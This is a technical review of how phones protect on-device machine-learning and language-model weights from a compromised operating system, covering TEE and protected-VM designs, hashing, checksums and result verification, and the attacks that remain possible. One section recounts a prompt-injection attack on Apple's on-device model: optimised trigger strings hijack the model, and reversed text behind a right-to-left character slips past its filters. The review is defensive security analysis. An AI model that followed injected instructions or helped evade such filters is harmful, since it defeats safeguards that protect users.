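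In *AnBridge* (2026), Farina, Della Corte and colleagues used a commercially available phone, a Google Pixel 7 Pro with Android 14, and made it easier to move an existing app's model into a pVM. Android apps often mix Java with compiled code, and the compiled code in a machine learning library frequently reads Java objects, which it can't reach from inside a pVM. AnBridge leaves those objects in the app and forwards each request across the boundary, so developers can move the compiled code without rewriting it. This adds about 600 lines to the trusted code in the pVM.

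The attacker controls the host OS and wants to copy or modify sensitive information in an app. One of the two example apps is designed to keep secret a food classifier of only 146 KB, and the other to protect a model from tampering.

An AnBridge measurement suggests that large models would load slowly in a pVM. Code in the pVM read a 50 MB file from the app's storage at up to 167 MB per second, compared with 74 MB per second through the pVM's virtual disk and 742 MB per second outside the pVM. (Farina and colleagues report a 3.5-fold gain over the virtual disk, but these speeds give about 2.3.) At 167 MB per second, an 8 GB model would take 48 seconds to load. FlexServe read that amount in 3.3 seconds, so a pVM for language models would need faster access to storage.

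Abdollahi and colleagues tested Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture on Arm's official simulator because no hardware for it existed yet. They used eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. Everything ran on the simulated CPU because the architecture could not yet assign an NPU to a realm. They trust the hardware, the EL3 monitor, the small manager that isolates realms, and a realm image from a party that both the phone's owner and the model's developer trust. The attacker is the phone's owner, who wants to extract the weights or learn about the training data.

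### What the protection costs

The papers choose different baselines, and the choice of baseline largely determines how good a result looks.

| System | What the researchers measured | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues, ASGARD | Time per inference, six small models | Unprotected, with the NPU | 1.36% faster to 6.07% slower |
| Wang and colleagues, TZ-LLM | TTFT on three sets of realistic prompts | Unprotected, reading weights from storage | 5.2–28.3% longer |
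| TZ-LLM | TTFT on prompts of fixed length | Unprotected, weights already in memory | Up to 8.5-fold overhead |
| TZ-LLM | TTFT on three sets of realistic prompts | Simple TrustZone design, CPU only | 76.1–90.9% shorter |
| TZ-LLM | Speed of generating later tokens | Unprotected, with the NPU | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Wu and colleagues, FlexServe | TTFT | Simple TrustZone design, CPU only | 10.05 times as fast on average |
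| FlexServe | TTFT | TrustZone with the NPU and pipelining | 2.44 times as fast on average |
| FlexServe | Speed of generating later tokens | Unprotected, with the NPU | 0.57–6.29% slower |
| Abdollahi and colleagues, CCA | Instructions per inference, in simulation | Same model in an ordinary virtual machine | 17–22% more |
| Farina and colleagues, AnBridge | Network and display calls | Same code without a virtual machine | 2–5% and 14% longer |

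FlexServe's 10.05-fold speedup is relative to a very slow protected system, whereas TZ-LLM's overhead of up to 28.3% is relative to an unprotected one, so the two figures are compatible. TZ-LLM's gain over its own simple TrustZone design works out at 4.2 to 11 times, similar to FlexServe's. The two simple designs and the prompts differ, so these figures don't show which system is faster.

Wu and colleagues compared FlexServe with an optimised TrustZone baseline that resembles TZ-LLM in using pipelining, the NPU and contiguous memory. They did not run TZ-LLM itself. In single-model tests without caching, FlexServe was on average 1.85 times as fast as the baseline. It had almost no advantage when memory was free, but its lead grew as memory filled up. FlexServe's approach to memory is probably better on a busy phone, though its exact advantage over TZ-LLM is unknown.

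The headline speedups also combine unlike tests. The 10.05 figure equals the average of 7.15 for single models, 8.84 for groups of models with a cache, and 14.15 for chains of tasks that run several models in turn. The last of these is based on the delay until the final model begins to answer, which includes the full running time of the earlier models. The 2.44 figure likewise equals the average of 1.85, 2.53 and 2.94, although Wu and colleagues give 2.53 as a maximum. For someone waiting for one assistant to answer, 7.15 and 1.85 are more relevant.

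Most of TZ-LLM's 8.5-fold overhead comes from loading the model again, which an unprotected phone would also have to do if it had given the memory to other apps. The overhead is largest for short prompts, because they leave little computation to do while the model loads. With 512-token prompts, it fell to between 13.0% and 18.9%.

In ASGARD's best result, the protected model ran faster than the unprotected one because Moon and colleagues had regrouped the operations that the NPU doesn't support, so that the processor handles several at once. Whenever the model reaches such an operation, the NPU sends an interrupt (a signal that it needs attention) to the host, which forces the processor to leave the virtual machine and return. For one text model, regrouping reduced the number of exits from 38 to 20 and the overhead from 33.88% to 3.26%. The unprotected version apparently kept its original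 order, and it might also have run faster with the new one.

The speed measurements from the simulated test are the least reliable. Arm's simulator counts instructions accurately but doesn't reproduce the behaviour of caches and memory, so Abdollahi and colleagues call their figures preliminary. Their baseline was also a virtual machine, so the table leaves out the overhead of moving a model from an ordinary app into one.

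Protection can also slow other apps, because stage-2 translation makes some memory accesses take longer. Wang and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.0% and a maximum of 9.8%, and cited this as a reason to use TrustZone's own memory controller. Wu and colleagues measured a 2.46% slowdown with different benchmarks and decided to switch the translation off between protected sessions. Restoring it takes about 3 milliseconds. A phone that runs pKVM already keeps stage-2 translation on for the host, so locking weights there would add less slowdown.

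None of these figures isolates the overhead of checking the weights. The 2.83-millisecond hash check that FlexServe reports covers the monitor, not the model. Decrypting 8 GB took 1.3 seconds on four CPU cores. Hashing the same amount would be additional work, some of which a pipeline could overlap with other steps.

### Integrity by design and integrity by test

In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues credit TEE systems of this kind only with stopping model theft. This matches what most of the researchers who built them set out to do, but in all of these systems the isolation, if it works, also stops a compromised kernel from overwriting the weights in memory.

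Testing that claim would mean giving an attacker control of the host kernel, having the attacker try to change the weights from the CPU and through a device, and comparing the model's answers with the originals. The test should also include altering the stored file before loading. The small patches from the attack experiments would suit this test because they change the answers without crashing the model. The papers on TZ-LLM, FlexServe, ASGARD and the Confidential Compute Architecture report no such test. They explain why each attack should fail, and the explanations are mostly convincing. But neither these explanations nor a speed benchmark can reveal a mistake in the code, such as an outdated table entry left in a processor's cache or a device whose DMA the monitor fails to restrict.

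The designs differ most in how they load the model. Wang and colleagues aim only for secrecy, yet TZ-LLM uses checksums to verify the model data that the host returns from storage. They don't specify the kind of checksum, which matters because an attacker can easily match a simple one meant to catch accidental errors, but not a cryptographic hash.

FlexServe is meant to guarantee integrity, but Wu and colleagues describe only decrypting the weights as they load, not checking that the weights are the developer's. Encryption that also detects changes would close this gap. FlexServe may use it, but the published design doesn't include it.

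FlexServe also signs a hash of each request together with a hash of the answer. The signed record contains no hash of the weights, so an answer from altered weights would get an equally valid signature. Wu and colleagues nevertheless present the signature as a guarantee that the answer came from the specified input and weights.

ASGARD receives the model directly from the model's developer over an authenticated connection, encrypts it with a key that belongs to the virtual machine, and leaves it in storage that the host controls. Moon and colleagues don't explain whether the virtual machine would detect a change when it reads the model back. The designs for TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD include no way to reject an older version of the model.

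Moon and colleagues identify a way to disturb the calculation without touching the weights. Because the host passes on the NPU's interrupts, a malicious host can falsely signal that a job has finished, and the model then continues with incomplete results. They treat this as a possible route to theft and judge it difficult to exploit, but an attacker who only wants wrong answers needs to do nothing more. They suggest that the hypervisor could check whether an interrupt is genuine. TZ-LLM prevents this attack by sending the NPU's interrupts to the secure world during protected jobs.

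Of these four papers, only the one on the Confidential Compute Architecture reports an attack the researchers ran, and it concerns privacy. Abdollahi and colleagues tried to work out whether particular images had been in a model's training data. An attacker who could see the weights succeeded more often than one who could only submit images and read the labels, by 8.3 percentage points on average, though the attacker without the weights did better in three of the 18 comparisons. The experiment measures how much the weights reveal to someone who has them. The researchers assumed that the realm would keep the weights hidden and did not test this by attacking it.

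## Checking weights and results instead of locking memory

Locking a model's memory requires a hypervisor or secure world that can take pages away from the host OS, and in practice some control over the NPU too. Researchers have also tried leaving the weights in ordinary memory, which the host can still write to, and checking for changes. Their systems hash the model when the app starts, repeat a quick checksum during use, or verify the results of the calculation. Many of the designers assumed a weaker attacker than a compromised OS, such as someone who rebuilds an app or flips bits with Rowhammer, so how well each check works against a compromised OS depends on where it runs and what it requires of the kernel.

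### One hash when the app starts

Hua, Li and Wang's *MMGuard* describes a tool that adds a start-up check to a finished Android app without needing its source code or training data. The tool unpacks the app, modifies the model, replaces the TensorFlow library with a version that checks models, and repackages the app. When the user first opens the AI feature, the new library computes the model's MD5 hash and compares it with a stored value. If they differ, the feature stops.

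MMGuard also makes the model harder to steal. It generates numbers from a secret token and subtracts them from some of the weights. The library adds them back during inference, so a copied model gives wrong answers in any other app.

In tests on five image classifiers, start-up took an average of 449 milliseconds longer. The delay ranged from 112 milliseconds for MobileNet to 952 for ResNet50, the largest model. Inference slowed by at most 3%. Hashing accounts for only part of the start-up delay, because the anti-theft changes also make the model file larger. An app that only needed to detect tampering could probably start faster.

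The tool's designers report that it worked automatically on 37 of 58 real apps (64%). Huang and colleagues report 37 of 43 (86%) in their survey, so the two sources probably count the failures differently. The designers attribute the failures to unfamiliar file formats and unsupported types of model or operation.

MD5 is a dated choice of hash. Anyone can now construct two files that share an MD5 hash, though nobody has a practical way to alter an existing file and keep its hash. An outsider would therefore struggle to get a changed model past the check, but a dishonest supplier could create harmless and harmful versions with the same hash, so that both pass. Using SHA-256 instead would prevent this.

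In a demonstration, the researchers put a tampered model into a protected app, and the app stopped before classifying anything. *MalModel*, the paper on hiding malware in weights, also advises developers to verify the signatures of model files at run time. But MMGuard checks the model only during initialisation, so the check would already have passed before an attack like that of Costales and colleagues, who overwrote weights in the memory of a running program.

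### Why the host can't do the checking

MMGuard's library runs inside the app, and a compromised kernel can write to the app's memory. The attacker can change the instruction that compares the two hashes so that the app always continues. They can also leave the library alone and make the kernel return the original file for hashing and the altered one for inference.

Hua and colleagues suggest keeping the correct hash in TrustZone or on a server. That stops an attacker from replacing the stored hash, but both of these attacks work without replacing it. Huang and colleagues similarly object to the whole approach because an attacker can reverse engineer, repackage or instrument any checking code that runs in the app.

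Sending the hash to the developer's server doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker can send the hash of the original model. The server could require a different hash each time, for example by having the phone hash the model together with a new random number. The attacker can still compute the correct hash from an untouched copy of the model kept in storage, while the assistant runs on the altered copy.

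A remote party checking the model in use needs a signed statement from hardware or firmware that measured the model directly. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* proposes this for small connected devices, using a standard kind of signed token to attest to both the device and its model. Other work on small devices checks only the software. In *LiteAtt*, Kohli and Sikdar (2026) have microcontrollers verify their own firmware while it runs, which doesn't establish that the weights are right.

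A design that uses a TEE can still rely on the kernel to protect the decrypted model. Thistle's *Linux memory protection*, documentation for a commercial product, describes a program in TrustZone that decrypts a model and places it in memory guarded by a kernel module. The module allows only an application with a valid signature to access that memory. This should stop other programs on the device from copying the weights, but an attacker who controls the kernel also controls the module.

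The check therefore has to run in a TEE or a hypervisor, and the model has to use the exact bytes that passed the check. Without a lock, a trusted program could copy one block of weights at a time into its own memory, hash the copy and compute with it. This is slow for language models because they read nearly all their weights for every token they generate. If hashing ran about as fast as decryption in FlexServe, the check would add more than a second to every token. With a lock, the phone hashes the weights once per load.

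### Cheaper checksums

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) aims to make a check fast enough to run whenever the processor fetches weights. It is designed to counter an attack that searches for the most damaging bits to flip in an image classifier with 8-bit weights. Ten such flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs from about 70% to 0.18%.

In 100 runs of this attack on ResNet-18, with ten flips each, 913 of the 1,000 flips hit the top bit of a weight. RADAR therefore concentrates on top bits. It divides the weights into groups, computes each group's sum, *M*, and stores two bits per group. One bit records whether *M*/128, rounded down, is odd or even, and the other records the same for *M*/256.

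Suppose a group has the weights 5, 20, −3 and 40. Their total is 62, and both divisions round down to 0, which is even. Flipping the top bit of the 5 changes it to −123 and the total to −66. Both divisions now round down to −1, which is odd, so the new bits no longer match the stored ones.

An attacker could cancel this out by also flipping the top bit of the −3, which turns it into 125 and brings the total back to 62. To prevent this, RADAR uses a secret key to decide whether to add or subtract each weight, so the attacker can't tell which pairs of flips would cancel. It also builds each group from weights that lie far apart in memory.

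RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips on ResNet-18. With groups of 512 weights, the stored bits took up 5.6 KB. In a simulation of small Arm processor cores, the checks lengthened inference by 1.83%, compared with nearly 10% for a cyclic redundancy check, a common error-detecting code.

When a group of weights fails the check, RADAR sets the whole group to zero and keeps running. After ten bit flips, this restored ResNet-18's accuracy to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. The paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 69%, which its results table doesn't support. Zeroing is a reasonable repair for random-looking damage, but the repaired model is no longer the one the developer released. An attacker could also exploit the repair, since one detectable change makes the system zero hundreds of good weights.

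RADAR was tested against an attacker who knew about the checksum but not the key. Adding ten bit flips to cancel the first ten achieved little once the groups mixed distant weights. Flipping the second-highest bit instead of the top one took about 30 flips to do similar damage to a smaller model, and RADAR suggests storing a third bit per group to detect those flips.

But they assumed that the attacker cannot corrupt the kernel. A compromised kernel could skip the checksum. Moving the checksum into a TEE would prevent that, but two bits per group would still be too few, because the kernel can write any value. Raising the 20 in the example to 60 changes the total from 62 to 102 without changing either stored bit. An attacker could use changes of this size to install a backdoor by adjusting many weights slightly, though they are no use to someone who needs maximum damage from ten bit flips.

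### Checking now and then

A system can also save time by checking less often, but *RADAR* cites earlier work in which attackers evaded periodic checks by changing weights between them. A compromised OS can do this easily, because it controls when programs run and can restore the original weights at any time.

Suppose a trusted program hashes the weights once an hour, at a random moment that the host cannot predict. The user asks one question an hour, and the model takes ten seconds to answer. If the attacker swaps in altered weights for only those ten seconds, an instantaneous check would catch them about once every 360 hours. A real check of several gigabytes takes seconds, and an attacker who notices it starting can restore the weights it hasn't reached yet.

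Checking the weights at each inference removes most of this freedom, but rehashing the whole model every time is slow. A compromise is to check a random sample of pages. For Llama 3.1 8B, checking 1% of the 1,966,080 pages means hashing about 19,661 pages, or 77 MiB, per inference.

If the attacker has altered one page, each inference has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance that the change escapes 100 inferences in a row is

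0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

The chance that the checks miss the altered page falls below 1% after 459 inferences. Until a check finds the page, the user receives answers from a tampered model, which is enough for some attacks because they only need to work once.

Sampling is more likely to detect changes that spread over many pages. If an attacker altered one page in each of the language model's 32 layers, much as Costales and colleagues patched every layer of their model, sampling would have about a 72% chance of missing all the changes during one inference and about a 4% chance over ten. An attack like OneFlip needs to alter only one weight, so sampling has only the low chance of catching it that it has for any single page.

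The trusted program could instead check a different 1% each time and cover the whole model in 100 inferences. But if the host can predict the schedule, the attacker only has to restore each page shortly before it is checked. Choosing pages at random prevents this as long as the host cannot see the choices in time to react. The program must also ensure that the NPU reads the same physical pages that the program checks.

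### Verifying the result of a multiplication

Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying a table of weights *W* by a list of inputs *x* to get a list of results *y*. A trusted program can leave this work to the host's processors, then test whether *y* is right using far less computation than repeating the multiplication would take. This test is called Freivalds' check, after Rūsiņš Freivalds, who described it in the 1970s.

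The trusted program first confirms that it has the developer's weights. It then picks a secret list of random numbers *r*, computes *s* = *rW* and stores both lists. Whenever the host returns a result, the program tests whether

*r* · *y* = *s* · *x*,

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A correct result always passes, because *r*(*Wx*) and (*rW*)*x* are the same number.

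Take a table *W* with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *r* = (5, 7). Then

*s* = (5×1 + 7×3, 5×2 + 7×4) = (26, 38).

For the input *x* = (1, 2), the correct result is *y* = (5, 11). The two sides of the test are 5×5 + 7×11 = 102 and 26×1 + 38×2 = 102, so the program accepts it. If an attacker changes the 4 in the table to a 5, the host returns (5, 13). The left side is then 5×5 + 7×13 = 116 while the right side is still 102, so the program rejects the result.

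The same test would reject a wrong result whatever the cause, including an NPU that fetched other weights or skipped part of the calculation, so the host can keep its ordinary NPU driver. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the multiplication takes 16.8 million steps and the test takes 8,192. For Llama 3.1 8B, the stored lists *s* for all the weight tables contain about 1.25 million numbers, or 10 MB at eight bytes each, which would fit in the secure world's limited memory.

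A wrong result passes only if its error, multiplied by *r*, gives zero. For any wrong entry in the result, once the rest of *r* is fixed, at most one value of the number in *r* that multiplies that entry makes the total zero. If each number in *r* is chosen at random from *N* possible values, the chance of accepting a wrong result is therefore at most 1 in *N*. With 24-bit random numbers, that is about 1 in 16.8 million, and testing with a second, independent *r* squares this bound.

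This guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't know *r*. An attacker who knows that *r* is (5, 7) can add 7 to the first result and subtract 5 from the second, which turns (5, 11) into (12, 6). The test still gives 5×12 + 7×6 = 102, so the program accepts a wrong answer. The list *s* must also stay secret. If the weights are public, an attacker who sees *s* can often work out *r*, here by solving two equations with two unknowns. A developer who uses this check to protect published weights therefore needs a TEE that can keep secrets, whereas a hash can be public.

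### Rounding and the steps in between

The test assumes exact arithmetic, but models often calculate in floating point, which rounds after each step. An NPU and a CPU may add the same products in a different order and get slightly different totals. The trusted program then has to accept nearly equal results, and an attacker can hide small errors within that allowance. Allowing a difference of 1 in the example would let (5.1, 11) pass, because it gives 102.5. Errors this small may not matter in one layer, but an attacker can choose them to push the answer in the same direction in every layer.

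Integer arithmetic avoids rounding. The product of an 8-bit weight and an 8-bit input is at most 16,384, and the sum of 4,096 such products is at most about 67 million. That fits in a 32-bit integer, so every processor gets exactly the same total. The NPU must return these full totals, because rescaling them to 8 bits first would discard digits that the test needs. Some formats for language models give every small group of weights its own floating-point scale, which reintroduces rounding into the multiplication.

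Freivalds' check also doesn't cover the steps between multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The trusted program has to perform those steps itself, or the attacker could alter them. Data must therefore cross between the TEE and the host at nearly every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with about four rounds of multiplication in each, so it needs nearly 130 exchanges per token, not counting the attention calculations.

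Slalom, a system by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, established this division of work for neural networks. It sends the multiplications to a GPU, verifies the results with Freivalds' check, and performs the other steps in the TEE. It can also encrypt the inputs to hide them from the GPU. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Slalom takes 14 times as long as unprotected inference to run ResNet-18. Verification without encryption should be faster, but the full isolation in TZ-LLM and FlexServe slowed token generation by only a few percent. Verifying results therefore looks more attractive on devices where the TEE cannot take over the accelerator.

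### Split models that keep secrets

Many later systems also split a model between a TEE and the host, but their designers mostly wanted to prevent theft of the model. A design that only hides the weights from the host looks much like one that verifies the host's work. The descriptions of SecDeep, TSQP and TEESlice below come from the survey by Huang and colleagues.

| System | What the host handles | Protection against altered weights or results |
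|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Multiplications | Freivalds' check on each result |
| SecDeep | Preparing the work and configuring the accelerator | Integrity checks on those steps; the TEE computes on the unencrypted data |
| TSQP | 8-bit operations | An integrity monitor |
| TEESlice | Multiplications in a public base model | A verifiable channel to the GPU |
| Amulet | The whole model in disguised form | None in its described workflow |
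| TensorShield | Weights that reveal little to a thief | Assumed, not designed |

SecDeep, TSQP and TEESlice all include some integrity protection, though the survey's summary table lists them only as defences against theft. SecDeep is the least like outsourcing, because it keeps the main calculation in the TEE and checks what the host does around it. TSQP keeps the scaling factors of a quantised model in the TEE, where an attacker can't change them. The attacker can still change the 8-bit weights outside, so TSQP's integrity depends on how much the monitor checks and how often. TEESlice splits a model into a public base and small private parts. Its verifiable channel matters for protection against tampering because the public base runs on a GPU that the attacker may control.

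Amulet disguises a model's weights, which can hinder tampering but does not detect it. The TEE multiplies each table of weights *X* by two secret random tables, *P* and *Q*, and gives the host the product *PXQ*. The host runs the disguised model on disguised inputs, and the TEE converts the final result back. Each inference needs only two exchanges between the TEE and the host, which keeps the delay to 2.8–4.8 times that of an unprotected model.

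If an attacker adds a change *E* to the disguised table, the effect is the same as changing the real weights to

*X* + *P*⁻¹*EQ*⁻¹.

Altering a single disguised number therefore changes the real table in a pattern that the attacker can't choose without knowing *P* and *Q*. This makes it hard to install a precise backdoor, but the attacker can still easily ruin the model. In Mao and colleagues' workflow, the TEE converts the returned result without checking it, so the user would get the ruined model's answer with no warning.

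*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) protects only the weights that would be most useful to someone stealing the model, and reportedly runs up to 25 times as fast as earlier systems that shield every layer. It assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, but also that the system detects any modified parameters or results and that moving parts of the model out of the TEE is "secure and tamper-proof". It therefore does not address the problem of a compromised OS changing weights.

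TensorShield's method of choosing what to protect is also poorly suited to preventing tampering. It scores each table of weights partly by how differently it makes the model behave from a publicly available one. A table that behaves as in the public model scores close to zero and can remain outside the TEE, because a thief could download it anyway. An attacker who wants to install a backdoor has no reason to avoid such a table, and the Groan attack needed only the public part of a model. Moon and colleagues, who built ASGARD, also criticise earlier split designs for leaving part of the model unprotected.

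Designs that guard against false results divide the work differently. Khalil Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) aim to provide both verification and secrecy in *Verifiable and confidential DNN inference on low-end edge devices*. They object that moving inference software into a TEE makes the trusted code large and specific to each application. In the research poster *TrustZone as a Secure Tensor Processor*, Park, Curran and Lin reduce the trusted code to four basic instructions that load data, store it, multiply matrices and do simple arithmetic. TrustZone executes these instructions, while the rest of the machine learning software stays on the host.

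Because TrustZone has little memory, Park and colleagues keep most of the data outside it, encrypted and with an authentication code that reveals any change. TrustZone adds each instruction it executes to a running hash, and a trusted server compares the final value with the one the model should produce. If the host skipped or reordered instructions, the hash would be different. Park and colleagues estimate a 17% overhead for ResNet-18, compared with running the same instructions without the security steps. The design cannot yet tell current data from an older copy with a valid code. They propose adding a unique identifier for each piece of data to the hash to fix this. The server receives the hash only after inference has finished, so a phone without a connection would have to show the answer unverified or make the user wait.

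## What an attacker can still do when the weights are locked

If a phone has locked and checked the weights, the inference code and everything else the model computes with, the model gives the correct answer to whatever input it receives. A compromised OS can still choose that input, change the answer afterwards or never run the model.

### What passes through the host

The host can still change a prompt before the secure world reads it, and an answer after the secure world has written it. When someone types a question to an assistant, the host's touchscreen driver receives the text. The app adds the developer's standing instructions, and perhaps a web page to summarise, and the host delivers the whole prompt to the trusted runtime. The host also carries the answer back and draws it on the screen. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019), which describes running private models in TrustZone, explains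 that secure-world programs exchange data with ordinary apps through memory buffers that the untrusted OS allocates, and the host can alter prompts and answers in those buffers.

A hash can't protect the user's question, because nobody knows in advance what the question will be. But the developer's standing instructions stay the same from one request to the next, so the developer can sign them along with the model's other settings, and the trusted runtime can itself add them to the prompt.

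The host also decides whether to consult the model. One of Farina and colleagues' example apps uses a model in a pVM to check comments against a social network's rules before posting them. A compromised OS can skip the check and send the comment straight to the network. To prevent this, the network's server could refuse any comment without an authentication code that the pVM computes over the approved text. The pVM in this design already shares a secret with the developer's server, so it could produce such a code.

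A host that wants a particular answer can also run the model many times. Suppose a language model picks its words partly at random and gives the answer the attacker wants 5% of the time. The chance of getting it at least once in 60 attempts is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

An attacker who controls the operating system can run the same prompt several times, deliver the answer they want and discard the others. The unmodified model produced every answer, so no check on the weights or the calculation would find a fault. A runtime that always picks the most likely next word would give the same answer each time, but the attacker could still reword the prompt until the model produced an answer they wanted.

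A compromised operating system can still keep a model from running. This is mostly a nuisance, but it lets an attacker bypass the model if an app treats a missing answer as approval. For example, if a comment checker posts everything when its model fails to start, an attacker can get the same result by blocking the model as by tampering with it.

### Changing the picture before the model receives it

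Before a camera image goes into a model, the app usually resizes it, turns it upright and rescales its colours, for instance by dividing each value from 0 to 255 by 255. This preprocessing is usually ordinary app code, separate from the model, and a small change to it can make a sound model useless. If the app divided by 25,500 instead, a bright pixel of 200 would become 0.008 rather than 0.78, and the model would receive an almost black picture.

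*Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on how Android apps prepare images for their models. The researchers collected 517 apps with TFLite models from Google Play, 320 of which used ML Kit, Google's library of ready-made features such as face detection. ML Kit stores each picture in an object that also records its height, width and rotation. The researchers unpacked the apps, changed the code that sets those three values, and rebuilt them, all without knowing anything about the models. Many developers obfuscate their code by renaming everything in it, but this leaves fixed numbers intact, so the researchers could find the code to change by searching for the numbers that ML Kit uses to mark image formats.

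Sang and colleagues inserted their code into 261 of the 320 apps, or 81.56%. They count these apps as successfully attacked, but they give much less evidence that the models then failed. They show two apps in which face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working after they changed the rotation. They also report that most of a random selection of altered apps misbehaved, but they don't give a number. Changing the height and width affected speed, and in tests on ML Kit's own sample code, larger pictures took longer to process. These changes disrupt a model but don't steer it towards a chosen answer. The researchers leave changes to the model's output for future work.

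In their survey, Huang and colleagues call such attacks impractical and detectable once an app is in use, because the attacker has to control the input or get a rebuilt app onto the phone. Neither obstacle applies to a compromised OS, which can change the rotation value in the running app's memory. Moving the preprocessing into the trusted runtime would protect that value, but the host's camera driver could still pass it an already rotated picture. Huang and colleagues therefore treat input integrity as a property of the whole path from the sensor to the model.

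An attacker who controls the picture can also add a faint pattern that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. The read-only policy makes this easier because it lets the host read the weights and calculate an effective pattern from them, as Zhou and colleagues did with TFLite models. Hiding the weights makes such a pattern harder to find, but the attacker can still search for one. Farina and colleagues' threat model excludes adversarial inputs from the host.

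### Changing behaviour through text alone

An attacker may not need to control the phone to attack a language model on it. *Rotten Apples*, a technical report from RSAC, which runs the RSA security conference, describes an attack on the language model built into Apple's operating systems. The attacker controls only part of a web page or email that an app gives the model to process. In this type of attack, called *prompt injection*, the model follows instructions contained in text that it should only process.

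Apps reach Apple's model through an interface that the operating system provides. As far as RSAC could tell, apps cannot access the weights directly, and every request passes through an input filter and an output filter. If either filter detects unsafe content, the request fails. An attacker therefore has to take over the model and get past both filters.

For the takeover, the researchers used a Neural Exec, a technique they published in 2024. An optimisation procedure finds two strings of apparent gibberish, which the attacker puts before and after an instruction. Together, the strings make the model carry out the enclosed instruction and ignore its original task. The same strings work with any instruction, even in the middle of a longer text that the attacker didn't write.

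To evade the filters, the researchers wrote the forbidden sentence backwards and put a Unicode character in front of it. This character, meant for languages such as Arabic, makes the letters after it display from right to left. The filters therefore processed harmless-looking reversed text, while the user would see the sentence the right way round.

Each test combined a randomly chosen task, such as converting a text to American spelling, with a random Wikipedia paragraph and an offensive or harmful sentence that the model was supposed to output. The attack succeeded in 76% of 100 tests. The tests measured whether the model produced the sentence, not whether users were harmed. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, a shorter account, suggests that attackers could have reached fitness data or family videos through apps that use the model, but neither account reports testing this.

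The shorter account also estimates that between 100,000 and more than a million people were using apps vulnerable to the attack. RSAC started from the number of reviews each app had and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one. That range spans a factor of ten, so the estimate gives little more than an order of magnitude. RSAC saw no sign of real attackers using the technique. It informed Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections with iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. RSAC gives no success rate for the updated systems.

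This attack changed no weights, so a phone with perfect write protection would have been just as vulnerable. The attack would be even easier for a compromised OS, which could write the prompt itself and presumably switch off any filter that runs in ordinary system software. Altering the weights does have one advantage for the attacker, because a model without its refusals behaves badly for everyone who uses it, while injected text affects only the requests that contain it.

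### If the attacker can replace the answer

These attacks raise the objection that protecting the weights seems pointless if a compromised OS can display any text on the screen. An attacker who wants an assistant to recommend a fraudulent payment page can have the kernel swap the web address in the assistant's correct answer, without having to design a backdoor.

Wu and colleagues concede that FlexServe can't stop a compromised kernel from reading or changing what an ordinary app sends to the model and gets back. FlexServe signs its answers, but the kernel can alter the app's code so that the app never checks the signature. Locked weights therefore offer almost no protection to someone chatting with an assistant in an ordinary app while an attacker controls the kernel.

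Locking the weights matters more when the model's output never passes through the host. FlexServe also accepts requests from other programs in the secure world, and it protects both the input and the output of those requests. A secure-world payment program could use a model to check whether a transaction looks fraudulent and refuse to sign if it does. An attacker who can't replace the model's output has a reason to modify the weights instead, which locking prevents.

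An answer can also pass safely through a compromised host if a remote machine checks it. A bank's server, for example, can use FlexServe's signature to detect a change to the request or the answer, even if the kernel has tampered with the app. The server has to know what the request should have been, and it should include a fresh random number in each request so that the host can't reuse an old answer. If the request contains a photo of a cheque, the signature proves what the model output for that photo, but not that the camera took it. The bank also needs to know that the right weights produced the answer, which FlexServe's signed record doesn't establish.

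Sharing a model between apps makes it more important to protect the weights, because one change to the weights of a system model like Apple's could affect every app that calls it. But an attacker who keeps control of the kernel can intercept the shared interface instead, which also takes only one change. Protecting the weights does more against an attacker with less access, such as one who can overwrite files but can't run code in the kernel.

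The best general argument for protecting the weights is that altered weights can outlast the attacker. Swapping answers requires malicious code that keeps running on the phone. Altered weights in a stored model file need no such code, and they still work after a security update has removed the attacker from the kernel. A search for malicious programs would then find only a file of numbers. A trusted runtime that compares the model with the developer's manifest would reject that file the next time it loaded. This protection comes mostly from the check, while the lock matters earlier, when the attacker still controls the kernel. Even a check in the repaired host OS would catch the change, unless the attacker had also tampered with that check.

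### Face unlock in three designs

In face unlock, much depends on the parts around the model. A vision model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and the phone scores how similar this list is to the one it stored when the owner enrolled. Suppose the phone accepts any score above 0.6, the owner usually scores 0.9, and a thief who has compromised the phone's OS scores 0.1.

If the phone locks only the weights, the thief can't modify the model to produce the owner's numbers for a stranger's face or for any face with a certain pair of glasses. But the host's camera driver can still replace the live image with a picture of the owner, and the phone's photo library is probably full of them. The unmodified model correctly gives that picture a high score.

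The second design adds a protected path from the camera to the trusted runtime. The hypervisor could assign the camera to the pVM while it takes the picture, which would stop other apps from using the camera during that time. Farina and colleagues' prototype similarly gives a pVM temporary exclusive use of a device. Alternatively, the camera system can sign its images. Apple's Face ID signs a sequence of infrared images and depth maps before sending them to the Secure Enclave, Apple's isolated security processor. The host could still replay an old signed recording of the owner, so the runtime also needs evidence that the images are new. Face ID randomizes the order of the images and depth maps, which Apple describes as a defence against both digital and physical fakes.

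The stored photo no longer works in this design, and altering the preprocessing also fails if the preprocessing has moved into the trusted runtime too. When the thief looks into the camera, the model correctly returns a score of 0.1. But if the host makes the decision, it can change the score to 0.9, lower the threshold to zero, or replace the owner's enrolled numbers with the thief's.

In the third design, the TEE keeps the enrolled numbers and the threshold, makes the comparison and acts on the result. Face ID makes the comparison in a protected part of the Neural Engine, Apple's NPU. Acting on the result is easy to leave out. If the TEE only signals the host to open the lock screen, a compromised OS can open it without that signal. The TEE has to control something the host lacks, such as a key that signs payments, and use it only after a match.

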